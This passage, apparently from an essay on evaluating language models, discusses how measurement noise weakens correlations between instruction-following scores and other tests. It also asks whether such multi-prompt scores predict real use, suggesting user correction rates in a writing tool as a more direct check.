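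Averaging over prompts would make such an analysis more informative, but it wouldn't help to separate instruction following from general ability, because it would strengthen correlations with unrelated tests as well as related ones. Measurement noise weakens correlations. The expected correlation between two tests is their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, a researcher would see about 0.66. Raising the first reliability to 0.9 would increase that to 0.81.

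Showing that a score predicts how a model behaves in use is harder. Kearns's held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as the others, and he acknowledges that they are contrived. WildIFEval is closer to real use because people wrote its requests for their own purposes, although a judge model decides whether each reply complies. A more direct test would record how often users of a writing tool have to repeat or correct an instruction with each model, and compare that rate with the model's multi-prompt score. If model size predicted the rate equally well, the score would help little more in choosing a model for that tool, however many wordings it averaged over.
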